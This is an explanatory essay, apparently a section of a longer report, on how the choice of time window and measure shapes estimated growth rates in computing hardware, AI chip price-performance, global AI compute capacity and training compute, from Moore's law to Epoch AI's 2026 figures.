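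The measurement problems apply to AI more directly. As AI models improve, people give them harder work, just as Waymo moved from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco. Naam's finding that time horizons on real work at OpenAI grew slowly could partly reflect this shift to harder work. As with disengagements, the remedy is to compare performance on each kind of task separately or hold the mix of tasks fixed. Growth in AI revenue or usage can also be split into customers, use per customer and price to find out whether the fastest-growing part can keep growing.

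## Computing hardware and training compute

Computing power grows when developers use more chips, use faster chips or run them for longer. Records of computing power go back more than a century, much further than those for AI models or robotaxis, so analysts have many more time windows to choose from. Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed in operations per second.

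### Moore's two doubling times

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, found that the number of components manufacturers could most cheaply fit on a chip had roughly doubled every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points and extended it ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the extension started from about 64 components.

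The forecast held up, but Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, expected slower growth from then on. He attributed past growth to three changes. The lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, enough to fit 25 times as many components into the same area. Chips had also become larger, and engineers had found better ways to pack components together. According to Semiconductor Digest, Moore thought the packing improvements would reach their limit within four or five years. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two.

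According to the Computer History Museum, Moore's newer data also included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Adding them would flatten the trend even if neither kind of chip had slowed down. The revised rate therefore combined a forecast about technology with a change in what Moore was counting. He stated it tentatively, saying that "the new slope might approximate a doubling every two years" (quoted in Mollick, 2006).

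Moore turned out to be right. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* puts the doubling time at about 24 months over the following 40 years. It also reports that Moore denied ever saying 18 months, the figure many people quote. That figure came from David House, an Intel executive, who was estimating chip performance, not transistor counts. Over ten years, doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months multiply a quantity by 1,024, 102 and 32, respectively.

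### Four answers about the mid-2000s

For decades, smaller transistors also meant faster chips. Moore pointed out in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster at the same power per unit of area, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. A transistor's switching power is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its old value, C and V also fall to 0.7 and f can rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip gets no hotter.

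By about 2005, engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors would leak too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink halves each transistor's area but leaves its power unchanged, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds at just under 4 billion cycles a second and put several processors on each chip instead.

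Whether computing slowed down depends on the measure. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017) gives growth rates for single-processor speed. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, estimated how many computations a unit of electricity could power. For operations per dollar, economist William Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001) covers the earlier period. The figure for the later period compares two Nvidia graphics cards in Epoch AI's data, the GTX 280 (2008) and the RTX 4090 (2022), with their launch prices of $649 and $1,599 adjusted for inflation.

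| Measure | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2 years | 2 years |
| Speed of a single processor | 1.7 years (1986–2003) | 3.3 years (2003–2011) |
| Operations per unit of electricity | 1.6 years (1946–2009) | 2.6 years (since 2000) |
| Operations per dollar | 1.6 years (1940–2001) | 2.3 years (2008–2022) |

Transistor counts show no break, while the growth in single-processor speed halved and later fell almost to zero. The electricity figures overlap because Koomey's first estimate covered 1946 to 2009, which already included nine years of slower growth that hardly affected the average. The dollar comparison is the weakest because it uses general-purpose computers for one era and graphics cards for another.

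Graphics cards kept improving because they contain thousands of small processors that work in parallel. Training a neural network requires huge numbers of multiplications that don't depend on one another, so AI developers could use these improvements when developers of most other software could not.

### Supercomputers on the TOP500 list

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since June 1993, by how fast they solve a standard set of linear equations. The next table lists the top-ranked machine over time.

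| Window | Speed of the top machine, in operations a second | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2013 | 60 billion to 33.9 quadrillion | 13 |
| June 2013 to November 2024 | 33.9 quadrillion to 1.74 quintillion | 24 |
| June 2013 to November 2015 | 33.9 quadrillion throughout | no growth |
| June 2018 to June 2022 | 122 quadrillion to 1.10 quintillion | 15 |
| June 2022 to November 2024 | 1.10 to 1.74 quintillion | 44 |

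The two long windows show a clear slowdown, with a slope ratio of about 0.5, but results from the short windows vary widely. China's Tianhe-2 held first place for six lists in a row, so an analyst in 2015 could have concluded that progress had stopped. By 2022, it could have seemed that progress had nearly returned to its old pace. Governments buy a new record-breaking machine only every few years, so any window too short to include several purchases mostly reflects when they placed their orders.

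The list is also a poor guide to AI computing, because companies seldom enter their AI machines and its benchmark requires 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely needs. A newer benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows shorter numbers for this reason. From 2019 to 2025, the power requirements of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year (doubling every 13 months) and their energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, so their performance grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Their hardware costs doubled every year. So while scientific supercomputing slowed, AI supercomputing grew very fast, largely because companies were willing to pay for bigger machines.

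### Shorter numbers and faster chips

A chip stores each number at a fixed length, such as 32 or 16 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them at once. Since 2016, manufacturers have added shorter formats for AI, along with tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying grids of numbers.

Suppose a line of chips gets ten times faster in four years. Its speed grows by a factor of 1.78 a year, or 0.83 doublings. If a fourfold gain came from replacing 16-bit numbers with 4-bit ones, only a 2.5-fold gain remains at fixed precision, and growth falls to a factor of 1.26 a year, or 0.33 doublings. Both figures are correct, and the higher one applies to developers who can use 4-bit numbers. But manufacturers can halve 4-bit numbers only twice more before reaching a single bit. An analyst who treats the gains from shorter formats as part of a steady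 trend will therefore forecast too much growth.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, shows the separate effects of tensor cores and shorter number formats. It can do about 67 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers with tensor cores, about 30 times as many. Tensor cores account for a factor of 7.4, although they also drop some bits from each number, and the shorter format accounts for the remaining factor of 4. Epoch AI states that the H100 is 59 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers than with 32-bit arithmetic, but the speeds in its table imply a factor of 30. The higher figure probably includes a feature that skips zeros.

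Across many chips, Epoch AI finds that tensor cores with 16-bit numbers are about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It attributes to these features about half of the overall improvement since they appeared. At a fixed 16 bits, it measures performance growth of 36% a year, a doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found the same doubling time with 47 chips, so there is little sign of acceleration at fixed precision.

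Manufacturers' figures rise much faster. BOND, an investment firm, reprinted Nvidia's comparison of data centres that cost $1 billion. In 2016, such a centre held 46,000 chips and performed 1 quintillion operations a second. In 2024, it held 11,000 chips and performed 220 quintillion. That is an increase of about 97% a year, but it compares different kinds of arithmetic. The 2016 figure works out to 22 trillion operations a second per chip, which matches the older chip's 16-bit speed. The 2024 figure works out to 20,000 trillion per chip, about nine times the 16-bit speed that Epoch AI lists for Nvidia's B200 of 2024. Using 16-bit speeds for both years, the billion-dollar data centre's performance rose about 25-fold in eight years, or 50% a year.

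Holding the number format fixed can mislead in the other direction. Epoch AI's table lists Nvidia's GB200 at 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, and the later Blackwell Ultra at only 160 trillion. The newer chip is just as fast in the 16-bit format, so Nvidia presumably gave the chip space to formats that customers use more. A chart of 8-bit whole-number speed would show a steep drop, even though it affected hardly any customers.

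Epoch AI's newer measure avoids both problems by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Halving the length and doubling the speed then cancel out. By this measure, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016. It costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is only about seven times as fast, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much 32-bit performance as it did in 2016.

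Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit performance, but notes that modern AI training usually uses faster, less precise arithmetic. The chart also leaves out electricity and cooling costs, which fall at their own rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for operations per watt.

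### A century of accelerating returns?

The boldest claims of acceleration in computing come from much longer series. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the growth of computing is itself speeding up. By his account, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. A shrinking doubling time means superexponential growth, which Kurzweil expected to continue.

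Nordhaus's figures instead suggest a single, very large increase in the growth rate, when electronics replaced mechanical calculators and clerks working by hand. He estimated that computing improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the Second World War, or 0.03 doublings a year. From 1940 to 2001, computing power per dollar grew by an average of 55% a year, or 0.63 doublings a year.

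The two accounts differ partly in where they divide the century. Kurzweil's first period runs from 1910 to 1950, so it combines three decades of slow improvement with the first decade of electronic computers. Averaging over both hides the sharp change around 1940 and gives a moderate growth rate, which makes the next period look like another step in a steady acceleration. Much of the smooth curve disappears if the periods are divided at 1940 instead.

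Other start dates change the result just as much. If the series starts in 1900, Nordhaus's figures imply average growth of about 31% a year, a pace that computing never sustained for long. A curve fitted to the whole century bends strongly upward because the series has a flat part followed by a steep one. If the series starts in 1940, it leaves out the wartime change, so any claim of acceleration must be based on changes within the electronic era.

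How the analyst adjusts prices matters much less. In a later paper, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used. Wages have risen faster than prices, so the cost of computing has fallen further relative to wages than relative to the prices of other goods. The two estimates differ by a factor of 45, which is only 2.5% a year over about 150 years. That is small compared with growth of 55% a year, but about as large as all the growth before the war, so the pre-war rate, and therefore the exact size of the speed-up, remains uncertain.

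Kurzweil's pattern does not continue in later data. If growth had kept speeding up, the doubling time after 2001 would have been less than one year, but the graphics cards of 2008 and 2022 give 2.3 years. He also predicted that $1,000 would buy 20 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. According to Epoch AI, the average AI chip sold in early 2023 provided about 560 billion bit-operations a second per dollar. At 16 bits, $1,000 bought 35 trillion operations a second, several hundred times less than he predicted. Even the RTX 4090, which provided raw speed much more cheaply, fell short by a factor of 30 to 50 with 8-bit numbers. The wartime acceleration appears with every start date well before 1940 and with either price standard, but the evidence that growth kept accelerating depends on ending the series around 2000.

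### AI chips since 2023

In its newest work on prices, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. After adjusting for inflation, a line fitted to the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025 rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The rate is 45% without the adjustment, which raises the prices of older chips by expressing them in 2025 dollars. The next table shows how uneven the growth was, using an average of the chips in Epoch AI's data weighted by spending. A value of 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

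| Window | Performance per dollar | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to second quarter of 2024 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 5% |
| Second quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 0.98 to 2.27 | 96% |
| Third to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.27 to 2.33 | 10% |
| First quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.92 to 2.33 | 40% |

The series rose mostly in one step, when buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which offers about twice as much compute per dollar. The value of individual chips hardly changed. The series therefore shows a dramatic acceleration if the window starts in mid-2024 and a stall if it starts in mid-2025. Estimating a lasting rate requires data from several generations, but these three years contain little more than one change of generation. Even switching from a fitted line to a line between the end points lowers the estimated rate from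 49% to 40%.

Measured price-performance depends on whose chips are in the data. Google's TPU v6e offers about 5.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the prices of Nvidia's chips also include Nvidia's profit margin. If companies bought more of Google's chips, measured price-performance would rise even if no chip had improved.

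Most of the recent growth in computing capacity came from increased spending. The next table uses the same data to split the growth in each quarter's chip sales into spending and performance per dollar.

| Period | Spending, growth factor a year | Performance per dollar, growth factor a year | New capacity, growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 5.9 | 1.03 | 6.1 |
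| First quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Growth in new capacity slowed by about 40% on a logarithmic scale. Spending growth slowed much more, but better chips offset part of that slowdown. If price-performance now stays flat until the next generation of chips, capacity can keep growing at the same rate only if spending growth speeds up again.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) estimates growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the doubling time at nine months, or growth of 2.5 times a year. The January figure covers total capacity and the November figure covers each quarter's additions, but the main difference is the start date. New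 capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average 3.3-fold a year. Both figures can therefore be right, and the slowdown between them happened mostly at the start of 2024.

Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it is not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had not recorded any sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

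Some of the chips that have been sold are also not yet in use. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. If the delay had grown from one quarter to two during 2025, the growth factor for installed capacity that year would have been about 25% lower than the one calculated from sales.

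The largest single sites have grown at about the pace of the January headline. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans to reach 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If that makes Hyperion the largest, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

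Computing capacity grows more slowly when measured in watts than in operations per second. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's own reports show that the electrical power of its computing fleet tripled each year. If the chips also became 40% more efficient each year, the fleet's capacity in operations per second grew about fourfold annually.

### Training compute: 3.4 months or ten?

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Its growth clearly shows how the choice of time window affects a measured trend. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 notable systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*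 (2022) and found much slower growth. The next table compares these estimates with the latest from Epoch AI and one from a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which Sevilla and colleagues summarise.

| Estimate | Systems | Window | Doubling time in months (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 notable systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
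| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 notable systems | September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 unusually large systems | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |
| Lyzhov | Largest systems only | 2018 to 2020 | more than 24 |
| Epoch AI | Five largest language models at any time | 2020 to 2026 | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) |

The first two rows use the same window and nearly agree, even though one includes twice as many systems, so OpenAI's result was not a mistake or a quirk of its small sample. Extending the window to 2022 lengthens the doubling time by half.

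In the longer window, however, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 4.5 months after December 2017, so growth was faster than the 5.7-month average both before and after that date. This is possible because the two fitted lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, 20 times lower. Several huge game-playing systems raised the end of the first line, and many ordinary models lowered the start of the second. A hinge could not represent this drop because its two parts have to join.

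Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed slightly after 2017 or companies had started a separate line of very large models in late 2015 while ordinary research continued as before. They preferred the second explanation because companies' budgets had changed so abruptly, but said they were not confident in the distinction. They had picked out the large models by eye before choosing a numerical threshold to match. The result doesn't depend much on that threshold, since lowering it to include 32 large models instead of 20 changed the large models' doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

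#### Which models count

OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Its appendix also lists important results that needed little compute. The next table shows growth from AlexNet, an image-recognition system from September 2012, to three possible end points. Compute is given in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.

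| Last system | Compute, in petaflop/s-days | Doubling time since AlexNet, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Google's neural translation system, September 2016 | 79 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | about 1,700 | 3.4 |
| The first transformer, June 2017 | 0.089 | 14 |

The translation system from a year before AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, gives nearly the same rate, so AlphaGo Zero did not create the fast trend by itself. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's selection was reasonable for measuring how much developers were willing to spend on their most ambitious projects, but the result is weak evidence of how much compute an important advance needed.

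An outlier can also make a trend look slower if it comes early in the window. In a series of record-setters, an unusually large early system raises the starting level and prevents later models from setting records. When Sevilla and colleagues left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the number of record-setters from 2016 to 2022 rose from seven to nine. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5 in their table, although their text gives about a year instead of 8.5 months.

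#### What happened to the 2018 forecast

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon end. It acknowledged that costs would eventually limit growth, but thought those limits were far away. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

Exponential growth would close that gap quickly. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. If a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending on the largest run had to grow more than eightfold a year. Starting from $5 million, it would reach $1 trillion in about six years. So the trend could not last beyond the early 2020s, even if a single developer bought all the hardware in the world.

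The trend ended much sooner. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend predicted more than 500 times as much. The gap has since grown. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero to that date gives about 2 × 10³¹, which is tens of thousands of times higher. Some developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their compute, so a larger run may exist, but not one large enough to match the trend.

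Sevilla and colleagues suggest several reasons for slower growth among the largest models: a worldwide chip shortage, the difficulty of running one training job on thousands of chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. AlphaGo Zero also cost an estimated $35 million, far more than GPT-3's $4.6 million. Its successors would have had to cost much more, when few companies could expect to earn the money back.

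#### The latest figures

Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to the yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew only about 2.5-fold a year, so developers must also have run their machines for longer or used a larger share of them. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. For example, if run times doubled every year, a three-month run would grow to a full year in two years.

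Starting in 2020 also makes growth look faster here, because it leaves out the stall of 2018 and 2019. The compute used in the largest known training run doubled about every 5.5 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, compared with about every 8 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. METR's time-horizon windows have the same problem, since a window that opens in 2024 leaves out most of a flat year. A 2020 start is easier to defend for language models alone, because AlphaGo Zero was not a language model and GPT-3 was the first language model to cost millions of dollars to train.

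One acceleration in training compute appears under nearly every choice of time window and models. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, and afterwards it doubled about every 6 months. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months for a period starting in 2010 and 5.7 months for one starting in 2012. The same change appears when only record-setting models are included. OpenAI had already found a similar change using older systems and dated it to about 2012. Compute doubled 3 to 4 times as fast after the change, a much larger difference than any between later windows.

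Training compute shows no comparable sign of a recent speed-up. Epoch AI's estimate of a 5.2-month doubling time since 2020 lies within the interval that Sevilla and colleagues gave for 2012 to 2022. This agrees with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration.
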